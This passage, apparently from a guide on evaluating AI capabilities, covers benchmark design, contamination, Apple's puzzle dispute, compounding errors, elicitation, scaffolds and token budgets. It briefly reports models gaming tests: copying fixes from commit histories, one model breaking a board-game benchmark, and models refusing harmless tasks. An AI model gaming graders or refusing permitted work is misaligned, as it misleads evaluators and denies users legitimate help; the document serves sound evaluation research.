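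The researchers then added detours. While a model was giving directions, they occasionally replaced its choice with a different legal turn, as if the driver had found a street closed. Anyone with a good map could carry on from the new position. But with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from a model trained on shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds, and it kept falling as detours became more frequent. When the researchers reconstructed the map that the model's directions implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some running in impossible directions or passing over other streets.

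A model can name a legal turn almost every time and still have an inaccurate map of Manhattan, because many intersections there allow the same turns. If it confuses two of them, its next direction will probably still be legal, and the mistake will show up only later in the route. Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore used two stricter measures. If two partial routes to the same destination have reached the same intersection, the model should allow the same continuations for both. If they have reached different intersections, it should recognise continuations that are possible from one but not from the other. The models often failed on these measures, even though nearly all their single turns were legal.

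One of the models, trained on random wandering instead of efficient trips, handled detours much better. The random trips presumably included many places where an efficient driver would never go. The bad map was therefore due at least partly to the training data, which can be changed, and not just to the use of a transformer.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues found something similar in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them accurately. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the forces on the planets. Its answers implied a law of gravity that was not Newton's and that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

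These were fairly small models, each trained on a single kind of data. The experiments don't show whether the large language models of late 2026 have a coherent map of Manhattan, but the method would work on them too. The tester has to make sure the change hasn't made the problem harder for everyone, because the score would then fall even if the model had the ability.

### Reading the transcripts

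An automatic grader for code checks the finished code, not how the model produced it. Programmers usually store a project with its commit history, the record of every change made to it. If a benchmark's copy of the project includes later changes, a model can copy the solution from them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because models had copied solutions from commit histories.

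The score is the same whether a model copied the fix or worked it out. The transcript, a log of everything the model wrote and every command it ran, usually shows which it did. Testers can also block the obvious ways to copy a fix in advance. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history after the original report and cuts off network access. It also publishes transcripts for most of the benchmarks it runs itself, so other people can look for tricks that its staff missed.

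They may well find some, because nobody can predict every trick. Stewart mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark.

Testers rarely have time to read every transcript, so it makes sense to start with the most surprising successes, such as the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. To make such successes easier to find, a benchmark could include a few tasks that no honest solver could pass, such as one whose tests require an arbitrary name that appears nowhere in the materials. A model that passes several of them has almost certainly seen the answers or found a way around the grader. In the transcripts, testers should give more weight to the commands a model ran and the files it opened than to its stated reasoning, which may not reflect how it got the answer.

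### Code that passes and code that people accept

SWE-bench, short for "software engineering benchmark", tests whether code passes tests, but a software engineer's code also has to be readable, fit in with the rest of the project and come with tests of its own. An open-source project's maintainers, the people who look after it, decide whether to merge (accept) a proposed change.

The evaluation organisation METR compared automatic tests with human review in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but when METR's staff reviewed its code, they found none of it ready to merge. The code typically had missing tests, bad formatting and poor quality. METR estimated that the changes that passed would each need another 20 to 30 minutes of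 work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task, so the agent's work was still useful. The sample was small and the model is now old.

METR (2026) later ran a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified, where the human fixes averaged about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in the earlier study. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed code that the automatic grader had passed, and they would have rejected about half of it. This shows that a SWE-bench score greatly overstates how much of a model's code is usable as it stands. It does not show that the models couldn't have produced acceptable code, because they had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human contributor normally would.

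Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's standard into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June, and *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) followed in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some grading criteria are blocking, so a solution that misses any of them scores zero. The others earn partial credit.

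FrontierCode's instructions are incomplete on purpose, because real requests usually leave things out. If a user reports a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a related part, a good solution should fix both. A careful engineer who read the code would find the second bug. OpenAI found that tests in SWE-bench Verified also checked for things that nobody had asked for, but an engineer could not have guessed, for example, that a function had to be called `get_annotation`. Telling the two kinds of hidden requirement apart takes judgment, and FrontierCode relies on its developers and auditors for this.

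Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at the October launch, with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score includes partial credit, so it is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A solution that misses a blocking criterion scores zero, and no solution can score above 100%. So if all tasks count equally, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's solutions met every blocking criterion, and the true share could be quite a bit higher.

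The stricter standard also separates the models more. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and leads by 28 on version 2.0. Outsiders have had less chance to check FrontierCode than SWE-bench, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info". Cognition also has a commercial interest in what counts as good AI-written code.

### Hidden attempts and checked proofs

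A model that usually fails can still produce one good demonstration video if it gets enough tries. Viewers need to know how many attempts there were, who chose the task and how much people helped. The easiest way to provide this is to fix the list of tasks and the number of attempts beforehand, then report everything. For Real-SWE, Specific Labs reported its full count of 640 attempts by eight combinations of model and software.

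For some successes, most of this suspicion is misplaced. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a program called a proof assistant check it. Whether a person or a model wrote the proof, the program accepts it only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms and from results it has already checked. A person still has to check that the theorem's statement is the intended one, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

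When a model's proof solves an open problem, checking the proof is enough to show that it is correct. Contamination cannot explain the success, because there was no published proof to memorise. The model may have combined techniques it learned from the literature, but human mathematicians do that too.

Even a correct proof does not show how likely the system is to solve the next problem. Suppose a company tries its model on 500 open problems and publishes three correct proofs, a success rate of 0.6%. If it had tried only those three problems, it could have published the same proofs with a success rate of 100%. Even the results on all 500 problems would be an imperfect guide, since the three solved problems may have been the ones closest to known methods.

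A proof also doesn't show who did the work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Faisal mentions came from Levent Alpöge working with Claude, so it is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together. To find out what Claude could have done alone, someone would have to go through the record of their work or give Claude another open problem without a mathematician's help.

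## Checking that a failure is not caused by the test

If a pupil does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor will start to suspect that the pupil cheated or memorised the questions. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use this example to show how people infer from a language model's failures that it lacks an ability. A model with the ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. If a model fails at one of these tasks, the ability is less likely to explain its successes elsewhere.

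The conclusion that a model failed a test because it lacks an ability is only as strong as the case against other explanations. Models were once notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so the mistake is weak evidence about its ability to count. Similarly, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

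Problems with a test can make a model seem less capable than it is. An item may have no solution, the grader may reject right answers, or the instructions may be ambiguous. The model may run out of tokens or time, or lack a tool that anyone doing the job would have. If the test compares models with people, the people may have had more help.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison that gave people more help than language models. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than the models on sentences like "The dogs that the man who owns the farms feeds are hungry", where "are" has to agree with the distant noun "dogs". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no examples. In 2023, Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, and the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people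 had faced.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models, the kind that write a long chain of thought before answering. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that can grow without any change in the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
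- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one piece of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

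The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size, and allowed Claude and the larger DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens but no tools.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that size, the reasoning models started to write less, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, but it still failed at about the same size. They suggested that current approaches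 may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus noted that first-semester AI students routinely solve the Tower of Hanoi, and wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence "seem truly remote". He also admitted that the argument is weaker because many people get the 8-disk version wrong.

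### Impossible crossings and long answers

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple had used a three-seat boat for the larger puzzles, and six or more pairs cannot cross in such a boat under these rules. The models had scored zero on these unsolvable puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from a revised version of their paper. They pointed out that most of their models had already failed the puzzle with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which can be solved in 11 moves. So the impossible puzzles made the results look worse than they were, but did not cause the collapse.

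Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. A solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write each move. Under a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can therefore list every move for twelve disks (4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens) but not for thirteen (8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens). But most models had collapsed before nine disks, where the full list needs only about 5,000 tokens, as Lawsen acknowledged.

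Lawsen suggested that the models were cutting their answers short, and quoted one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first error usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. If a model had only stopped too soon, the moves it did list would have been correct. They also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The instructions for Blocks World had a different fault. The researchers told models to find the shortest solution, but the grader accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding a reasonably short one, so a model that followed the instructions may have worked on a harder problem than the one the researchers graded.

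Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a few trials, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models could state the general method, though they may have memorised it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. It does not show that they could work through all 32,767 moves themselves.

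Shojaee and colleagues defended the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. Banning tools is a fair way to test what a model can do without them, but the results do not carry over to a system that can write and run programs.

### Failures that remained

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving the model ten attempts at each size. They used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. Any number of pairs can cross in a boat that holds four or more people, but at most five pairs can cross in a three-seat boat and at most three in a two-seat boat.

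Gemini solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, over and over, so that no actor is ever apart from their agent. The solution takes 197 crossings but needs only one idea. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where few solutions exist. It easily solved the puzzle with a two-seat boat, though, so even in 2025, not all reasoning models failed with three pairs as the ones Apple tested did.

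On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached, so it never had to write a long answer. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth within the rules without getting closer to the goal.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came from the puzzle's complexity, not the length of the output. Their experiment is evidence against an output limit, but all 255 moves still had to be right, even when they were split between requests.

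### How small errors produce a collapse

The formula for k independent successes in a row, p^k, also applies to the moves of a puzzle. If p is the accuracy per move, the chance of solving the n-disk Tower of Hanoi is

p^(2^n − 1).

The table shows the result for three levels of accuracy.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
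| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.1% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.1% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time looks competent at the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks and nearly helpless with 15, although its accuracy per move is the same. Solving the puzzle with one more disk means solving the smaller puzzle twice, with one move in between, so each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. That chance is 66% with 12 disks, 44% with 13, 19% with 14 and 4% with 15.

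One of Apple's own results fits this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time and collapsed at nine disks. A constant error rate of 0.67% per move would give success rates of 18% with eight disks and 3% with nine, so the drop could occur without any new kind of difficulty at the ninth disk.

A small improvement in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. Under the same assumptions, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates that a model with accuracy p on each step can complete tasks of ln s / ln p steps at a chosen success rate s. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks about ten times as long.

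The formula assumes that every move is equally risky, that one mistake does not make another more or less likely, and that the model never corrects itself. Real models break these assumptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at the same move on average, whatever the number of disks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on repetitive tasks, earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes independent errors as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In the work it reviews, failures cluster at particular stages, and agents tend either to do fine or to go badly off course.

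Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the independent formula fits poorly, and proposed another. They suppose that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a task of length c, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, the noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

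accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 100 were still 63%, accuracy would be about 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Correlated errors can therefore make accuracy fall even more suddenly than independent errors do.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts. Their Tower of Hanoi always had 10 disks, with the labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would not work. The prompt supplied an algorithm and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, although the puzzle stayed the same size. This is better evidence than Apple's that length alone can cause a collapse, because Apple added disks, which changes the puzzle as well as the length of the solution.

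The researchers took the good fit as evidence against a failure of reasoning. It is some evidence, but they chose r and q separately for each task and model, and other mechanisms could produce similar curves. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, until the researchers prompted the model to use one fixed method. Prompts can also reduce the errors. When the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to label each digit with its place before multiplying, it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

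To check whether randomness was to blame, Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token. It still collapsed, one disk earlier than before. Temperature zero removes chance from the choice of tokens, but it does not correct any small errors in the probabilities the network computes. There is also only one standard 8-disk puzzle, so the model should give nearly the same answer every time at temperature zero, and repeated attempts add little information to the first.

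If accumulated slips caused the collapse, they would also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help, since the model may have already known the method but failed to carry it out. That is still a weakness for anyone who needs 255 correct moves from a model working alone, but it is different from being unable to work out a plan, and better accuracy on each step might fix it. To tell the two apart, *LEAD* (2026) supplies the strategy and asks for both the move and the position after it, so the tester can see if the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

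### Nine puzzles and one prompt for each

Later models did better on some of Apple's puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at Blocks World, using its chain of thought to work out which blocks it has to clear first. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests, and it and Gemini 3 Pro both did well at River Crossing. But GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. All these models have successors, so the results probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

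Utsho and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles got harder, and attributed this to "fundamental limitations" in keeping track of a situation, satisfying many constraints and planning several steps ahead. Their design cannot support that conclusion, because they used one prompt template per puzzle, without worked examples or tools, and did not raise the token limit for the harder levels. They recorded a "collapse" if a model ran out of tokens or gave an answer the grader could not read. They also concluded that larger token budgets alone do not produce scalable competence, although they had not varied the budget in a controlled way.

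Their main argument is that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually as puzzles grew, while pattern matching would fail abruptly. But their section on the Tower of Hanoi gives the formula for compounding errors, which produces an abrupt fall in accuracy even when the error rate per step is constant. A model that followed the right algorithm with occasional slips would therefore look like a pattern matcher by their standard.

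The Sudoku results suggest that the format matters too. Nearly every model failed at every level, and even GPT-5 Pro passed only the first. The prompt gave the grid as a string of 81 characters and required the answer in the same form. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the standard GPT-5 solved four of the five hard instances of Solo, a Sudoku-type puzzle. Those grids may have been easier, but a tester should still try a different layout before deciding that GPT-5 Pro cannot do Sudoku.

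In the Solo results, GPT-5 solved all five "trivial" and all five "normal" instances but none of the five "easy" ones, on which it spent only about 800 tokens each. A model that can solve the normal instances can probably solve the easy ones too, so the first step is to check those five items and their grading for problems.

A faulty test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Rubik's Cube was an exception in the nine-puzzle study, with a high average pass rate, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth level. Utsho and colleagues call this "exceptional resilience". But their summary of the prompts lists the scramble, the sequence of turns that mixed up the cube, as the input. Undoing those turns in reverse order solves the cube, so a model could pass without knowing a general method. A smaller fault is that their Checker Jumping grader, as printed, would accept an illegal jump over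 a piece of the same colour.

The study supports the narrower claim that, with these prompts and budgets and without tools, all six models became less reliable as the puzzles got harder, some much sooner than others. Utsho and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that different prompts, worked examples or tools might change where the models fail. The study also leaves open whether more tokens or further training would help, and it cannot show that the architecture is at fault.

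### A checklist for a fair test

Some recent studies control the conditions more closely. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) gave people and three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the same puzzle boards and instructions, except that it presented sequences differently to people and models. It collected 100 responses from each model for every puzzle and condition, and varied both the prompt and the reasoning effort. The models had one turn, no tools and at most 8,192 tokens. Between 98.0% and 99.9% of their responses were valid, so unreadable answers can explain very few of the failures.

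A tester who wants to conclude that a model lacks an ability should be able to show the following.

1. Every item has a solution. The tester has solved it, or had a program do so, and has run known right and wrong answers through the grader.
2. The instructions ask for what the grader checks. If any valid solution will pass, the prompt does not demand the shortest one.
3. The full answer fits within the token and time limits, with room for working. The report counts answers that were cut off or unreadable separately from wrong ones.
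4. The tools match the claim. A test of mental arithmetic can forbid a calculator, but a test of whether an agent can do a bookkeeper's job should not.
5. People and models get the same instructions, examples, practice and feedback. If the people had ten practice rounds with corrections, the model gets ten worked rounds in its prompt.
6. The human score comes from people who actually took the test under those conditions, not from a guess about what any competent adult could do.
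7. The failure survives a change of wording and layout that leaves the problem the same.
8. The test varies length separately from difficulty, and records the first error in each answer. Many short puzzles that need real planning, and long ones that repeat a simple step, will help to separate poor planning from accumulated slips.
9. There are enough attempts. At 95% confidence, five failures out of five still allow a true success rate of up to 45%, and 25 out of 25 allow up to 11%.

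## Getting the best performance out of a model before calling it unable

A model can fail a fair test because the tester used a clumsy prompt, left out a useful tool or set too small a budget. Elicitation means ruling out these causes. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computation would have.

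It makes sense to try the easiest changes first. Rewording a prompt or adding a few worked examples may take an hour. Building tools and a good scaffold can take days. Bigger token budgets and repeated attempts cost money on every task. Light fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training, comes last because many testers lack the access it requires, and because it can teach a model something new instead of bringing out abilities it already has.

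### Prompts and worked examples

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete a sentence about either the colour Anna had in mind or the real one. Base models, which have had no post-training, did badly on the real colour because they tended to repeat whichever colour came last. A few worked examples in the prompt fixed this. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test questions, so the models can't just have learned which clause to copy.

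More elaborate prompts are not always better. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared a simple step-by-step prompt with a more complicated one that added constraints. The constraints helped GPT-4o, but GPT-5 did better without them. GPT-5 scored 96.4% on 1,317 problems with the simple prompt and 2.4 points lower with the complicated one, which is about 31 extra mistakes. A prompt tuned for one model can lower its successor's score, so the search for a good prompt has to start again with each new model.

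Transcripts of failed attempts are the best guide to what to change. Some models refuse a harmless task, claim to have no internet access when they have a browser, or describe the work instead of doing it. Others hand in an unchecked answer with most of their budget left. Adding a sentence to the prompt will often fix this kind of failure on every task. It usually won't fix a mistake in difficult reasoning, which is better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

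### Keeping some tasks back

Choosing the prompt with the best score favours prompts that scored well by luck. To avoid this, testers can tune on one set of tasks and report the score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends a three-way split in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which refers readers to AISI's protocol for the details. The tester explores by hand on two to five tasks, tunes on 70–80% of the tasks, and keeps the remaining 20–30% unseen until a single final evaluation.

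On a benchmark with 100 tasks, this could leave only 25 for the final score, too few to rule out that the model occasionally succeeds. The guide gives its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of tasks can hold back far more of them for the final score.

The guide also asks testers to record each change they make, why they made it and what effect it had, and to include the settings they abandoned. AISI has its researchers report negative results, and asks for a baseline and a pilot study before the main experiment. These records matter most when testers conclude that a model can't do something, because readers who see only the final prompt can't judge how thorough the search was.

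Companies that host a model sometimes run a compressed or misconfigured version of it. The International Network therefore suggests comparing early results with the scores published by the model's developer, which takes minutes.

### When the scaffold does the work

Comparing scores from different scaffolds is a problem beyond ARC-AGI-3. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) addresses it by running five models in the same three scaffolds on the same tasks.

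Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, measured how much scaffolds could help a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. Other models, mostly stronger ones, wrote the scaffolds. The test had 3,900 questions about what people believe and want. Each scaffold-writing model got 195 sample questions with answers, which it could use to test and revise its scaffold.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% with a plain prompt and averaged 76.3% over 57 runs with scaffolds. The best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, raised the score to 91.2%. That scaffold corrected 1,717 wrong answers and made 105 right answers wrong.

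Together, the eight strongest scaffolds corrected 97% of the small model's errors. This figure overstates how well they work, because an error counts as corrected if any one scaffold got the question right, and many questions had only two or three possible answers. If eight scaffolds guessed at random on a two-choice question, at least one would be right 99.6% of the time. Their average performance is more informative. On average, each scaffold corrected about 83% of the errors and turned about 7% of the right answers into wrong ones.

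It's also doubtful how much GPT-5.4-mini contributed to this result. Many scaffolds answered questions with ordinary code, without calling the model. The best scaffold handled 86% of the questions this way, and another, which scored 87.9%, handled practically all of them this way. So the 91.2% mainly measures a program written by GPT-5.5, which had spotted regularities in the sample questions. It shows that most of these questions don't need a large model, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-5.4-mini can reason about beliefs.

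GPT-5.4-mini also averaged 66% in one coding environment and 71% in another with scaffolds it wrote itself. No stronger model helped, so these scores are better evidence of what it can do. Anyone who tests a model inside an elaborate scaffold should report how many answers came from the model.

Most of the remaining errors in the eight strongest scaffolds were of a few kinds. One benchmark has questions about beliefs nested inside other beliefs, such as "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the ball is?" Accuracy was 99.9% on questions with no nesting and 70.0% on those with four levels of it. Accuracy was also lower when characters deceived each other. The scaffolds also had trouble inferring people's goals from their actions, scoring 68% on the hardest type of question.

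The small model's remaining failures on questions about goals were mostly a fixable gap rather than a limit of the model. Qian and colleagues also report results for the same GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold that people designed. With this scaffold, the model scored 98% on the benchmark that includes those questions, compared with 84% with the best automatic scaffold. On nested beliefs, it scored 87%, compared with 80%.

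Scaffolds can also hurt performance. Gemini 3.5 Flash was already good at some of the benchmarks, and adding a scaffold lowered its average score in 9 of 20 comparisons. Evaluators should therefore keep the plain prompt as an option through the final comparison.

### What more tokens bought

In June 2026, AISI researchers published the most thorough study so far of how a model's budget affects its score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

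- FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems. The study used 12 of them.
- Humanity's Last Exam asks expert-level questions from many academic subjects.
- Terminal-Bench sets tasks for an agent with a command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro is the coding benchmark that OpenAI recommended and later found to be full of faulty tasks.
- HealthBench asks for replies to medical conversations, which a grader checks against doctors' criteria.

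They also reused data from two sets of cybersecurity tests. One has 71 tasks in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden "flag". The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

All the models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. The token limit for each run was between 5 and 30 million, depending on the benchmark, and models could submit up to 999 answers. When a run got long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. Each model did ten runs of each task. In five, it was told after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other five it was told only that the answer had been saved.

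The table shows the average gain from increasing the budget from its usual size to the largest in the study. Where published budgets vary, the usual size is the top of their range. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
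| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose only slightly, but the token budget grew by less than half. The last column shows that, relative to the budget increase, Terminal-Bench improved more than Humanity's Last Exam did. This figure is rough, partly because Terminal-Bench usually has a time limit, which the researchers had to convert into tokens. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens making little difference, since a budget 625 times larger added almost nothing to the score.

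The two large gains are uncertain too. The study reports a spread of ±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as large as the gains. With 12 problems, a gain of 11.7 points means about one and a half more problems solved. Even so, someone who had stopped at a million tokens would have blamed the models for failures caused by the token budget.

Readers often can't check for this from published scores. McFadyen and colleagues looked through 61 sources, including company announcements, papers and leaderboards, and found no stated token budget in 42 of them.

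### When a curve counts as flat

If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not found the model's best performance even with that scaffold. To decide whether a curve had flattened, the researchers compared the score y at the largest budget B with the score at half that budget:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

This is the improvement in points per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the token budget. They called anything under 1 a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, that means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

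That standard is strict given the amount of data. A model's curve for a benchmark with 100 right-or-wrong tasks is based on 500 runs with each kind of feedback, so two late successes are enough for it to count as rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one late success is enough. A pattern across many models is much more reliable than how any single curve is classified.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with data on the flag-finding tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving.

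A curve can also flatten either because the model is stuck or because it has already completed most of the task. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck near the bottom, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack.

Many runs ended well before using up their tokens. To save money, the researchers stopped a run when a second model judged that at least the last three answers were equivalent. This rule ended 94% of the runs without feedback on FrontierMath and 98% of those on Humanity's Last Exam. So a plateau at 5 million tokens often means that the model had settled on an answer long before. It might have done better if something had pushed it to start over.

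### New tasks, fewer tokens or steadier results

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one never solved, by needing fewer tokens, or by solving the same tasks more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, efficiency and reliability.

Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Requiring two successes filters out most flukes. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, it has a 41% chance of at least one success in five runs but an 8% chance of at least two. Efficiency is the number of tokens the model uses to solve the tasks within reach, and reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed.

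Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They were more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench, but more efficient on only four of the six. Efficiency is hard to compare because newer models also solve harder tasks, which probably take more tokens and make the models look less efficient. The researchers repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model had solved, and got much the same result.

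A small token budget understates a newer model's abilities more than an older one's. If testers keep the old budget so that results stay comparable, they may conclude that progress has slowed when the newer models have only run out of tokens on the harder tasks. It's safer to test both generations over the same wide range of budgets.

### Telling the model whether it is right

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more than one answer raised the score by 9.3 points when they got no feedback and by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right. Feedback made much less difference on FrontierMath, where the score rose by 5.3 points without it and 7.5 points with it.

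A model that is told whether each submission is correct has to produce the right answer, but it doesn't have to recognise it. In an extreme case, if the answer is a whole number from 1 to 10, a model with ten submissions can always succeed by trying every number. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, but a model can still do well by guessing repeatedly on other questions with few plausible answers.

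Even the runs without feedback were scored generously. A run counted as a success if any submitted answer was right, including an answer the model later replaced with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good reply and then made it worse.

The right score depends on the claim. A programmer can run tests and a mathematician can use a proof assistant, so feedback is realistic for their work. A patient who asks about a rash can't check the answers this way, so the model has to pick the good one itself.

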